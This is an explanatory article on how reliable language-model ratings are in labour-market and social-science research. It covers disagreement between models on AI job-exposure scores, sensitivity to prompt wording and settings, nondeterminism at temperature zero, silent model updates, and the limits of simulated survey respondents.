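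Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, a 3.6-fold gap. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes this range as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion piece by Yin, describes it as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". Northwestern's description fits the paper, whose abstract reports the gap as one in mean exposure. The share of occupations at high risk varied even more, from 3 to 51 per cent.

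The models' ratings also differed for particular jobs. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower. Lund and colleagues report that ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Ratings differed less for purely physical and purely linguistic work.

Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores in a standard difference-in-differences analysis, which compares how employment changed over time in more and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on the model. For US counties, one model's scores produced a statistically significant negative estimate, and another's produced a positive estimate that was not significant. The opinion piece describes the second result as predicting employment gains, which is too strong because an insignificant estimate is compatible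 with no change. But a researcher who used only the first model could have published a job loss that the second model's scores would not support.

Switching models can change the sign of an estimate if the models consistently rate particular jobs differently. Random errors that are unrelated to the job usually weaken a relationship rather than reverse it. But if one model consistently scores accountants higher than another does, every county with many accountants moves up the exposure scale, and anything else that happened in those counties then affects the estimate.

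### Nine models and British jobs

Henseke and colleagues ran a larger comparison, using British data and nine models from three developers: three versions of Google's Gemini, five of OpenAI's GPT and one of GLM, from a Chinese company. The models rated 44 general work activities, such as writing long documents or using physical strength, separately for each of 25 occupational groups, for a total of 1,100 combinations.

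For each combination, a model had to spread probabilities over four categories. E0 means no meaningful exposure, E1 means that a chatbot alone would save at least a quarter of the time, E2 means that it would need other software to do so, and E3 covers savings that depend on reading images. The researchers then used a survey in which British workers had rated how important each activity was in their own job. For a worker who gives task *k* an importance of *Iₖ*, from 0 to 1, the exposure score is

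G = Σₖ *Iₖ* × [P(E1)ₖ + 0.5 × (P(E2)ₖ + P(E3)ₖ)] / Σₖ *Iₖ*

Dividing by total importance stops jobs with longer lists of essential tasks from scoring higher for that reason alone.

This invented example has two council workers, a highways inspector and a road repairer, and two models, A and B. Model A gives "writing long documents" a probability of 0.1 for E0, 0.7 for E1 and 0.2 for E2, so its score for the task is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. Model B's ratings are more cautious. For simplicity, each model gives a task the same score in both jobs.

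| Task | Importance to inspector | Importance to repairer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing long documents | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Advising residents | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Physical stamina | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspector's exposure | | | 0.525 | 0.35 |
| Repairer's exposure | | | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Both models give the inspector a higher score than the repairer. But if a report defines "highly exposed" as a score above 0.5, the inspector qualifies only with model A's score.

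In the real data, too, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent, depending only on the model. Average exposure varied much less, from 0.29 to 0.46. A cut-off magnifies differences between models because many jobs have similar scores. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.46 would put about 34 per cent of jobs above 0.5, and an average of 0.29 would put under 2 per cent above it. Changing the required time saving can produce a similar swing with the same model. When Henseke and colleagues raised it from a quarter to a half, the share above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 per cent, while the order of the jobs barely changed.

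Rankings vary less between models than the ratings themselves, because they aren't affected by whether a model's ratings are high or low overall. The rank correlation between pairs of models (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship) ran from 0.74 to 0.92. In all nine models' ratings, physical strength and stamina ranked last of the 44 activities, and jobs in the two higher-skilled groups were more exposed on average than jobs in the two lower-skilled groups. Finer distinctions depended more on the model. Media professionals, for example, ranked third of 78 occupations on average, but anywhere from first to fifteenth in individual models' rankings. Changing the model could therefore alter a list of the ten most exposed occupations, but it would not change the finding that professional work is more exposed than manual work.

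Using models from several companies doesn't capture all the disagreement. Switching between versions of Gemini changed the ranking about as much as switching between companies, and far more than running the same model again. Most of the disagreement was specific to particular combinations of task and occupation, so averaging helps. If a single rating has reliability *r* and the raters' errors are independent, the average of *n* ratings has reliability *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Henseke and colleagues' single-model reliability of 0.75 gives 0.96 for nine, which matches what they found.

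### Pay and job adverts

Because exposure levels were so unstable, Henseke and colleagues used only rankings in their economic analysis. They ran each calculation nine times, once with each model's ranking. They report differences per interquartile range, the distance between a job a quarter of the way up the exposure ranking and one three-quarters of the way up.

The pay analysis covered 279,709 employees. Compared with 2022, hourly pay from 2023 to early 2026 was about 2 per cent lower for each interquartile-range increase in exposure to AI. All nine models gave a statistically significant fall of between 1.8 and 2.2 per cent, so the choice of model made little difference to this estimate.

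Before the researchers accounted for home working, new online job adverts after 2022 fell by about 13 per cent per interquartile range of exposure, and all nine models again gave significant negative results. But jobs that AI might affect are often ones people can do from home, and demand for home workers was changing over the same years for other reasons. When the researchers allowed for this, the pooled estimate became positive and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Seven of the models gave a significant increase in adverts for more exposed jobs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gave a very small decrease.

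The job advert result is fragile because adjusting for suitability for home working removes most of the variation in exposure. Exposure and suitability for home working have a correlation of 0.82 across occupations, which squares to about 0.67, so only about a third of the variation in exposure remains. The models agree that office work is more exposed than manual work, but the adjustment removes much of that difference. The adjusted result depends mostly on comparisons between jobs that are equally easy to do from home, and the models disagree more about those.

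To keep this disagreement visible in a single figure, Henseke and colleagues borrowed a formula from the statistician Donald Rubin. It adds the usual sampling variance, averaged over the models, to the variance between the models' estimates:

Total variance = average sampling variance + (1 + 1/*m*) × variance between models

Here *m* is the number of models. Disagreement between models accounted for about 5 per cent of the total for pay and 98 per cent for adverts after the home-working adjustment. The share for adverts was already 92 per cent before the adjustment, when all nine results were negative, so a high share doesn't mean that the direction of a result is in doubt. The share can also be high because a large dataset leaves little sampling error, and this one has more than a million combinations of occupation, place and quarter.

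Even the pay result doesn't show that AI lowered wages, because the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations was already narrowing between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Even if nine models agree on which jobs are exposed, their agreement doesn't explain why pay in those jobs changed.

### Why some comparisons find close agreement

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, found that the choice of model hardly mattered. They rated 17,951 O*NET tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, and the correlations between models ranged from 0.965 to 0.971 at the level of occupations. They ran the comparison to see whether their index had the problem that Yin and colleagues had found.

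They asked instead how easily a company could train AI to do a task through reinforcement learning, in which a system practises and receives a score for each attempt. Following the prompt, the model first decides whether the task requires a physical body. If it does, the task scores zero. Otherwise the model rates it from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as whether a computer could check the result, and writes a short justification before each rating. The final score is the average of the eight ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

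The physical test probably accounts for much of the agreement. Each pair of models gave the same answer to it at least 93 per cent of the time, and about 43 per cent of tasks scored zero. Any two lists with dishwashers at the bottom and payroll clerks at the top will correlate strongly, however they rank the jobs in between. The paper's index has a correlation of 0.91 with the GPT-4 beta scores across all tasks, but only 0.38 across tasks that need no physical work. These figures compare two indices rather than two models, but they show how much the contrast between desk and manual work can raise a correlation. Comparing the three models on desk tasks alone would be a harder test.

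Averaging also increases agreement between models. The mean of eight ratings on a ten-point scale smooths out small differences, whereas Eloundou and colleagues' rubric forces a borderline task into one of three categories. Averaging tasks into occupations smooths the scores further, and correlations between models were lower for individual tasks, at 0.87 to 0.90.

Part of the contrast comes from the choice of statistic. Yin and colleagues' figure of 57 per cent is the rate of exact matches between labels. A correlation ignores any constant difference, so two models would correlate perfectly if one always scored ten points higher. In the reinforcement learning study, average scores were 29.0 and 29.3 for two of the models and 33.1 for the third. That difference is much smaller than the gap between 0.14 and 0.51, but it would still affect a count of jobs above a cut-off.

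The choice of statistic cannot explain all of the difference between the findings, because Yin has also said that the models' rankings "barely correlate", while Henseke and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.74. The difference may come from the rubric. When Henseke and colleagues gave one of their models the original three-way rubric, its ratings had an agreement of only 0.57 with its ratings under their own rubric, which was lower than the agreement between any two of the nine models. The choice of models could also matter, since each of the three studies used a different set. Giving both rubrics to the same models would help separate the two explanations.

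Exposure ratings may also have no single right answer. Asirvatham and colleagues found GPT models generally indistinguishable from human raters on tasks with human labels, such as rating how "pro innovation" a speech is, where the evidence is in the text. Rating exposure from a one-line description requires assumptions about the workplace, the worker and the software, and these can reasonably differ between models.

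### Reporting every model's result

Yin and colleagues recommend that any study using AI-generated exposure scores report results from several models. Henseke and colleagues go further and calculate the final estimate with each model's scores. They publish every result, the lowest and highest, and a pooled figure whose margin of error includes the disagreement between models. Reporting only the range of exposure scores would not be enough, because the same nine sets of scores produced nearly identical results for pay but conflicting results for job adverts.

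The Tony Blair Institute could have repeated the rating with other models and published the saving in pounds for each. A difference of five percentage points of working time between models would have changed the gross saving by about £12 billion. The institute could still have led with a central estimate, and ministers would have known how much it depended on the use of GPT-4.

The range covers only the models that someone chose to include, so it needs careful wording. Three similar models will give a narrow range, and one outdated model can widen it. Henseke and colleagues chose their nine models to vary by company and generation, and they warn that their pooled margin of error doesn't describe all possible models. An author may also try several models and publish only the most convenient result, and readers will not know unless the author lists every model tried.

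Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Henseke and colleagues write the rating that model *r* gives to a combination *c* as

G꜀(*r*) = G꜀* + b꜀ + δ꜀(*r*) + u꜀(*r*)

G꜀* is the true exposure, δ is an error typical of a company or version, and *u* is an error specific to that model and that task. Averaging over more models shrinks δ and *u*, but not *b*, the error that all the models share. If a task's true exposure is 0.3 and every model overstates it by 0.2, the average of nine models, or of nine hundred, will be close to 0.5, and the models' close agreement would make this wrong answer look more reliable.

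A shared error is plausible because the models learned from much of the same text, including years of articles about which jobs AI will change, and their ratings may reflect a common belief about exposure. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) argues more specifically that the Eloundou scores largely capture how much thinking a job involves. If so, a study that finds falling employment in "exposed" jobs may have found a trend in mental work generally. Adding more models would not reveal this, since all their ratings could measure thinking instead of exposure to AI.

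Henseke and colleagues' index had almost the same correlation with Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings (0.758) as with their GPT-4 ratings (0.753), so its results are unlikely to reflect only a bias that language models share. But people read many of the same articles that models are trained on, and could share the same mistaken beliefs.

A better check is to compare the ratings with what workers do. In Henseke and colleagues' survey, reported use of AI software among the most exposed fifth of workers rose from 31 per cent in late 2023 to 47 per cent in the first half of 2024, while among the least exposed fifth it did not rise. People also used Claude more often for the activities that the models rated as more exposed. This evidence supports the ranking, but not any particular level of exposure. Even the survey is not fully independent, because workers who have heard that AI helps with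 a task may be more likely to call the software they use for it AI.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans which tasks they used generative AI for. Exposure scores explained some of the differences in use between occupations and tasks, but far from all of them. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used generative AI, so people doing very similar work often differed in whether they used it, which a rating of their job could not predict.

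## Prompt wording, settings and repeated runs

Using the same model throughout removes only some of the variation in results. Henseke and colleagues found that a different rubric can change the model's ratings. Things that should make no difference can also change them, such as the order of the categories, the other items in the same request, or instructions that the analyst didn't write.

### Wording, examples and output format

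Guides to writing prompts often recommend describing the model as an expert, asking it to reason step by step, and including labelled examples. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested all three techniques on six open-weight models, using the same hardware and prompt templates throughout. The models labelled approval in EU Council debates, references to climate impacts in European Parliament speeches, the tone of economic news, and the topics of New Zealand parliamentary speeches.

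None of the techniques helped reliably. On average across the models, the expert description and the step-by-step request made almost no difference, but some individual scores rose or fell sharply. On the climate task, Llama 3.1's F1 score rose from 0.57 to 0.64 with step-by-step reasoning and fell to 0.23 with the expert description. Step-by-step reasoning also cut DeepSeek R1's score on economic news from 0.71 to 0.47. Examples raised DeepSeek's climate score from 0.39 to 0.68, yet they lowered the average scores of the two models that had done best without them. The climate scores are less certain than the others, because two of the task's three steps used only about 112 and 45 sentences.

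*What's in a Prompt?*, by Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, reports a large experiment on prompt design. As McLaren and colleagues summarise it, small changes in a prompt could greatly change how many items received each label, and models were less accurate when they had to return a number instead of a named category. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add that the order of the categories and the prompt's length and specificity can also affect a label.

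Some of this instability comes from unclear definitions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling from 14 political science papers with 13 models and three trained human coders. The models disagreed with one another most about the texts that the humans also disagreed about. Clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement among the humans and among the more capable models.

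*Appendix B* (2026), the published methodology for Skills England's UK Standard Skills Classification, reports a similar problem. The classification links occupations to the skills they require, and an early version gave each pairing of an occupation and a skill a single importance score. The same prompt and data produced significantly different scores from one run to the next, even with GPT-5.4. The occupations are broad. Application developers, for example, use many different programming languages. If only 5 per cent of them need a particular language, but those few cannot work without it, 5 and 95 are both defensible importance scores.

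The team replaced the single question with two, asking first how likely a role in the occupation is to require the skill, and then how important the skill is in roles that do require it. The scores became significantly more consistent and matched a sample of independent assessments better. *Appendix B* includes the new prompt but not how much the old scores varied. This matters because the team usually dropped pairings with low scores, so an unstable score could add a skill to an occupation's list in one run and remove it in the next.

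### Other items in the same prompt

Labelling one document per request is expensive because every request repeats the instructions. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) calculate that labelling 100,000 texts on four variables takes 400,000 requests if each covers one text and one variable, but only 4,000 if each covers 25 texts and all four variables.

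In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) found that language models rated tasks differently when a prompt contained many tasks instead of one. They used two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, to rate how much of each O*NET task an AI agent could take over, from 0 (no meaningful role) to 3 (the whole task). In a pilot, they compared ratings from prompts with 25 tasks against ratings from prompts with one. They required a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of at least 0.80. Agreement was 0.60 for Sonnet and 0.56 for Haiku, so the main study used one task per prompt.

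Pipal and colleagues tested eight models on 3,962 tweets that experts had already labeled. With up to 100 tweets per prompt, six of the models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. But at 250 or more, two small OpenAI reasoning models lost 27 to 36 points and often returned output that the researchers' script couldn't read.

The two studies reached different conclusions partly because they measured different things. Accuracy can stay the same while many labels change. Suppose a model labels 100 tweets as relevant or irrelevant and gets 80 right, whether it receives them singly or in groups. If it gets a different 20 wrong each time, 40 labels have changed. The studies also asked for different kinds of judgment. A tweet usually contains the evidence for its own label, whereas a model asked "how much of this task could an agent do?" may compare the task with others in the prompt.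 Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño left example tasks out of their rubric so that none could influence the ratings, but in a prompt with 25 tasks, the model can still compare each one with the other 24.

Language models can label documents better when they can compare them with others. *Memory Is All You Need* (2025) found that letting GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 use their own earlier labels improved performance by 5 to 25 per cent on two political science datasets. But each label then depends on the ones before it, so the order of the documents becomes part of the method. An analyst who groups items or keeps earlier labels in the prompt should first compare the results with single-item labels on a sample, then report the group size and the order.

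### Instructions and defaults from other software

A prompt often passes through other software before it reaches the model. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño sent theirs through Claude Code, a programming tool that by default adds instructions describing the model as a coding agent with tools. They replaced those instructions with one neutral sentence for the main study, then rated 1,500 tasks again with the default instructions to measure the difference.

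Sonnet rated 37.6 per cent of tasks as at least partly delegable with the neutral sentence and 56.8 per cent with the default instructions. Repeating the neutral prompt would not have revealed this difference, because Sonnet gave the same level 95 per cent of the time on 100 tasks that it rated twice. Haiku's share barely changed, from 54.9 to 56.2 per cent, but its individual ratings changed more between the two wordings than when the researchers repeated the same prompt.

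Sonnet's neutral ratings agreed more closely with a blind human rating of 300 tasks (a weighted kappa of 0.85, against 0.61 with the default instructions). That supports the researchers' choice, although one of them led the human rating. The human raters classed 45.7 per cent of their tasks as at least partly delegable, roughly midway between Sonnet's two results. Policy analysts who use chat assistants usually can't remove the standing instructions, so they have fewer ways to address the problem.

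Software can also change a setting without the user's knowledge. Agno, a library for building AI agents, treated a temperature of zero as if the user had left the setting blank, so Claude ran at its default temperature, close to 1. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) announced the correction in May. Before then, a researcher could have set the temperature to zero and unknowingly reported the wrong value. Recording the library's version would let a reader work out whether the error affected a study.

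### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same reply

The evidence indicates that identical prompts can produce different replies even at temperature zero, although in principle the replies should be identical. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in *GYROval* (2026), warns that "results will not be fully deterministic". The AI company Cohere's documentation, *Temperature*, says instead that the replies will always be identical.

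Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why repeated runs of the same prompt can produce different output. A model's calculations involve enormous numbers of additions, and because computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, the order in which they add them can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

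A hosted model can reply differently to the same prompt, even when the analyst changes nothing, because of other customers' traffic. The hosting company processes many customers' requests together, and the number it processes at once depends on how busy the server is. That number affects how the server divides up its additions, which affects the last digits of the score for each possible next word. If two words have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

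*GYROval* reports that Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. When the lab switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of server load, all 1,000 replies were identical. This software reduces the number of requests a server can process by about a third, and companies that host models don't guarantee identical replies. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own machines can choose the slower software.

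Replies can differ in wording and still give the same label. Short answers give small numerical differences fewer chances to change the output, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes. Rewording a prompt can change replies more than server noise does. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) ran GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, at temperature zero. The number of distinct replies was about 24 per cent of the number of runs when the prompt stayed the same, and 57 per cent when the researchers varied it.

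### Settings for reasoning models and agents

Many reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so Pipal and colleagues had to run GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano at temperature 1, while their other six models ran at zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave a graduate economics exam to many models, requested zero every time but warns that not all of them applied it. A methods section that reports "temperature 0" for every model may therefore describe the setting requested rather than the one used. *M-GATE* (2026), a language test for models, handles this well by putting an asterisk beside the temperature wherever a model didn't accept zero. It also cites evidence that repeated runs vary most for reasoning models, because an early difference can grow over a long chain of intermediate text.

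Reasoning models usually also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much of this intermediate text they produce. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how often models answered four versions of an easy question correctly in four runs of each. Raising the effort from low to the highest level tested increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate from 35.3 to 67.6 per cent, but made almost no difference to Gemini 4 Neon's. Because the effect varies so much between models, a model's name without its effort level may not identify what produced a result.

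Analysts who use agents need to keep a longer record. An agent is a model that carries out a series of steps, often with tools such as web search or code execution. Any web pages it finds become part of its input, and the same search may return different pages next month. Some assistants also keep information from earlier conversations, so two analysts who type the same question may be sending different prompts. To let someone reconstruct a result, the analyst would have to record which tools were on, whether memory was on, what the agent searched for, and which pages it opened and when.

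Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño avoided most of this in their main study by turning off the tools and starting every request without any history. They logged the software version, the model's identifier, a code that identifies the exact prompt, and the outcome of each request. They used web search only in a separate check, where another Claude model could run up to four searches per task and listed the evidence for each rating. For open-weight models, McLaren and colleagues also recommend reporting the hardware and any quantisation (compression of the model's parameters).

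### One reply, three wordings and 60 runs

Suppose the council's analyst takes the reply from the resident who accepts a 20 mph limit provided the main road stays at 30, and runs it through the model 20 times under each of three prompt wordings. Wording A asks whether the writer supports the proposal, opposes it or is unclear. Wording B lists the same categories in reverse order. Wording C asks the model to "classify the writer's position". The category definitions, model version and temperature (set to 1) stay the same. The results below are invented.

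| Wording | Runs labelled "support" | Runs labelled "unclear" | Share "support" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| B | 13 | 7 | 65% |
| C | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| All | 36 | 24 | 60% |

If a share *p* of a wording's runs returns "support", the variance between those runs is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.09 for wording A, 0.23 for B and 0.19 for C, an average of 0.168. The variance of the three shares around their mean of 60 per cent is 0.072. Adding 0.168 and 0.072 gives 0.24, the variance across all 60 runs, so differences between the wordings account for about 30 per cent of the total.

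The gap between wordings is probably not due to chance. If wording made no difference, a share based on 20 runs would usually fall within about 11 percentage points of 60 percent. Wording A's share is 30 points above that figure and wording C's is 35 points below. Running each wording 2,000 times would measure the three shares more precisely but would not bring them closer together.

In the council's full set of 100 replies, 55 were always labelled "support" and ten were borderline. If all ten behave like this one, the average count of supporters would be 64 with wording A, 61.5 with B and 57.5 with C. Setting the temperature to zero would make each count steadier but widen the gap between C and the other two. The program would always choose the more likely label, so A and B would both give 65 and C would give 55. *GYROval* quotes a warning that a lower temperature can turn random variation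 into bias.

The analyst should publish the three prompts, the settings, the number of runs, and the average and spread for each wording. If the report needs a single figure, the analyst could write that about 61 replies supported the limit, with averages from 57.5 to 64 depending on the wording. The analyst should also read the ten unstable replies and decide whether conditional support counts, since the definition evidently left that unclear.

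For a large dataset, a prompt stability score summarises this kind of test in one number. Each run counts as a separate coder, and the score measures their agreement, for example with Krippendorff's alpha, across repeats of one prompt or across several wordings. Easy items can inflate the score. In the council example, alpha across the three wordings would be about 0.9, which most researchers would consider excellent, even though the choice of wording changes the headline count by more than six.

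Kelly and colleagues measured how the answers of 18 models varied between close variants of a question and between repeated runs. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four variants, and ran each question six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When success required four correct runs on each of the four variants, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Even a model with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right each time would pass this test only about 85 per cent of the time.

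Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in every run, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Repeating a prompt would reveal only the inconsistent answers. The percentages don't apply to labelling documents, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had failed, and almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

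### Trying many prompts and reporting one

An analyst who tried all three wordings could publish only the count of 64, name the model and print wording A in full. Every statement would be true, but readers would not know that another reasonable wording gave 57.5. This resembles running several statistical analyses and reporting only the most striking one, and it can happen without any intent to mislead. People tend to stop revising a prompt when the results look right, and results often look right when they match expectations. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that nobody expects researchers to report every prompt they tried. According to McLaren and colleagues, *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that rewording alone could make almost any hypothesis statistically significant.

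Choosing the prompt that best matches the gold labels is more defensible, but it can still exaggerate accuracy. Suppose an analyst tests 20 prompts on 100 gold labels, and every prompt is really 80 per cent accurate. Chance alone would move each score by about four percentage points. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 87 per cent on average. In practice the prompts would make many of the same mistakes, which would reduce the exaggeration without removing it. McLaren and colleagues recommend setting aside some gold labels before choosing the prompt, then using them once to measure the final prompt's accuracy.

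A fixed template limits the choices from the start. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's template sets out the task, defines each category, lists signs that a text does or doesn't belong to it, gives a rule for borderline cases and specifies the format of the answer. This makes it easier to compare studies and see where two prompts differ. But the researcher still writes the definitions, and for the council's count the rule on conditional support matters more than the layout. The template also has spaces for a role and for labelled examples, but McLaren and colleagues found in their tests that both made some models perform worse. They suggest giving the model the human coders' codebook unchanged, which leaves less room for adjustment but doesn't make a vague codebook clearer.

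Researchers can go further by preregistering a study, which means filing a dated plan with a registry before collecting the main results. Readers can later compare the plan with what the researchers did. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño registered their hypotheses, models and sampling plan, along with a digital fingerprint of the rubric. The fingerprint would change if anyone altered a single character of the rubric, and their script would not start the main run unless the two matched.

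They also published a dated list of departures from the plan. They had planned to use three human raters for 1,500 tasks but, citing time and cost, used a single combined rating for each of 300 tasks. They excluded four countries after seeing results, then showed that including them would have changed the main estimate only from 35.17 to 35.20 per cent. Without a registered plan, readers would have had less reason to ask about either change.

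A registration doesn't record what researchers tried beforehand. The researchers ran the pilot that ruled out grouping tasks before they registered the study, even though they call the 0.80 minimum "preregistered". They disclosed the pilot, but a less careful team could try 50 prompts, register the most convenient one and follow the plan perfectly. The registration is under embargo until 31 January 2027, so outsiders have to rely on the researchers' description of it.

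Researchers who commit to a prompt too early may be unable to fix its flaws. If Skills England's team had committed to the single importance score, it would have had to use a question that produced unstable answers. It is better to develop the prompt on a small set of items, record every version, and register the final one before running the rest. The plan can include more than one wording. The council's analyst could register A, B and C together and promise to publish the count from each, so that nobody could choose among them after seeing the results.

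## Model updates and withdrawn models

If the council's analyst registers all three prompts, a colleague can send the same text to the model next year. The count may still change, because the model's owner may have replaced it and kept the name. This is called version drift. Comparing a single run from each year is a poor way to detect it, because with the council's standard deviation of 1.6, about one pair of runs in four would differ by three or more even if the model stayed the same. If the analyst ran the prompt ten times each year and the average fell from 60 to 57, the fall would be about four times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance.

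### What a model's name refers to

Companies that sell access to models usually offer both dated and undated model names, and an undated name may point to whichever release the company currently prefers. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera list GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5-pro and GPT-5.5-chat-latest among the names in OpenAI's API, and warn that names containing "latest" update silently. A script that uses such a name can run for a year and use several different models without producing an error message.

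Even careful studies sometimes use undated model names. Corti and Siraj (2026), in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, had three models score the environmental positions in 41 party manifestos from the 2024 European Parliament election. They write that they pinned each model to a specific version to guard against silent updates. Two of the names they give, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20, end in a date. The third, gemini-2.5-pro, has no date. It may also refer to a single release, but a reader can't tell from the name. A silent update to Gemini would probably have a limited effect, because the published scores are averages across the three models. If Gemini's scores shifted by 0.3 on the scale of 0 to 5, the average would move by 0.1.

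Elephant in the Lab's *The invisible orchestrator* contrasts a label such as "GPT-4o" with a numbered release of the statistics program SPSS, which will perform the same operation in two years. On this view, the label refers to a service that the company keeps adjusting, so a paper's methods section is out of date as soon as the paper appears. This is a fair description of the brand name but too strong for the dated release of GPT-4o that Corti and Siraj used.

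Companies eventually retire even dated releases. After the retirement date, a request to the old name may fail or may go to a successor model. A failed request is better for research because the analyst notices it.

Some chat products also choose between several models for each question, which makes the product's name even less informative. Suppose such a product sends short consultation replies to a small model and long ones to a larger one. The small model labels conditional support as "support", and the larger one labels it "unclear". If businesses write longer replies than residents, support among businesses will look lower only because a different model classified their replies. Reporting the product's name and the date wouldn't reveal this. An analyst can avoid the problem by using a script to send requests to a dated version of a model, but only 8 per cent of respondents in the APPAM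 survey had that kind of access.

### ChatGPT as a survey respondent in 2023

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT could stand in for people in opinion surveys, and the model changed during data collection. The benchmark was the American National Election Study, an academic survey in which people rate their feelings towards social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

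For each of 7,530 people who took the survey in 2016 or 2020, the researchers wrote a description giving the person's age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. They then told GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as that person. They aimed for 30 simulated respondents per real one, each rating 16 groups, or about 3.6 million scores in total.

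Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one, and the groups ranked in roughly the same order. But the simulated answers varied too little, and simulated partisans were too extreme by 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats, for example, rated liberals more favorably and conservatives less favorably than real Democrats did.

Too little variation can ruin the design of a later survey. Bisbee and colleagues imagined a researcher who uses the simulated data to decide how many people to interview in order to test whether hostility between the parties has grown since 2012. The required sample is roughly proportional to

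(standard deviation / expected change)²

In the real survey, the standard deviation was 31.4 and the change was 7.8 points, so the squared ratio of the two was about 16.2. In the simulated data, they were 16.1 and 12.5, and the squared ratio was about 1.7. Based on the simulated data, 33 partisans would be enough for a 99 per cent chance of detecting the change, but based on the real data, about 300 would be needed. A survey of 33 real partisans would detect the real change less than a third of the time.

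The simulated data reproduced the relationships between answers and personal characteristics less accurately than the averages. The researchers ran 22 regressions, one for each of 11 groups in each of the two years, to estimate how much each characteristic was associated with warmer or colder feelings, with the others held constant. Some 48 per cent of the coefficients from the simulated data differed significantly from those from the real survey, and 32 per cent of those had the opposite sign, or about 15 per cent of all the coefficients.

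With thousands of respondents, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so not every one of these errors would mislead a reader. But policy researchers often want to know who supports something, as well as how many people do, and they need accurate coefficients to find out who. This was also an easy test for the model, because the survey is famous, American, and predates the model's training cutoff. The model did worse on other questions, surveys and countries.

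Bisbee and colleagues ran a simpler prompt in April, June and July 2023 to see whether the answers changed over time. OpenAI replaced the default release of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 25 June, between the second and third runs. The researchers fitted a line relating each later set of scores to the April scores. If nothing had changed and the model had no randomness, the slope would be 1. Randomness alone pushes the slope below 1, because some of April's extreme scores are due to chance and are less extreme when the prompt is run again. The researchers allowed for this with a placebo test that resampled the April data.

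The researchers could not distinguish the June slope of 0.93 from the placebo. By July, the scores had moved substantially towards the middle, with the coldest rising and the warmest falling by a smaller amount. The update is the obvious explanation, although the researchers could not say what OpenAI had changed or why it had this effect.

If a think tank had treated the April and July runs as two waves of an opinion poll, it could have reported that Americans' coldest feelings towards other groups had softened over the summer, even though neither run measured any American's opinion. Any organisation that tracks simulated opinion from month to month risks the same error each time the model changes.

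The researchers ran their main analysis on a release that was available only until September 2023. *Political Analysis* published the paper the following May, so by then no reader could repeat that analysis with the same model.

### Later work on simulated respondents

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the 48 per cent figure is a poor guide to how current models would perform. But doubts about using models as respondents remain, partly because researchers have found similar problems in simulated experiments.

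Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, used a GPT-3.5 model to repeat 14 psychology studies that a large replication project had already repeated with human participants. They could analyse only eight of the simulated studies. The model reproduced three of the eight original results (37.5 per cent) and the same share of the replication project's results.

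In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova and colleagues (2025) tested a more modest use of simulated participants, which was to help identify published findings that fail when other researchers repeat the study. The F1 score was 0.77 with Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, compared with 0.67 with GPT-4o and 0.55 with Qwen 2 7B. A score of 0.77 might be good enough to help decide which studies to repeat first, but it is not good enough to replace repeating them.

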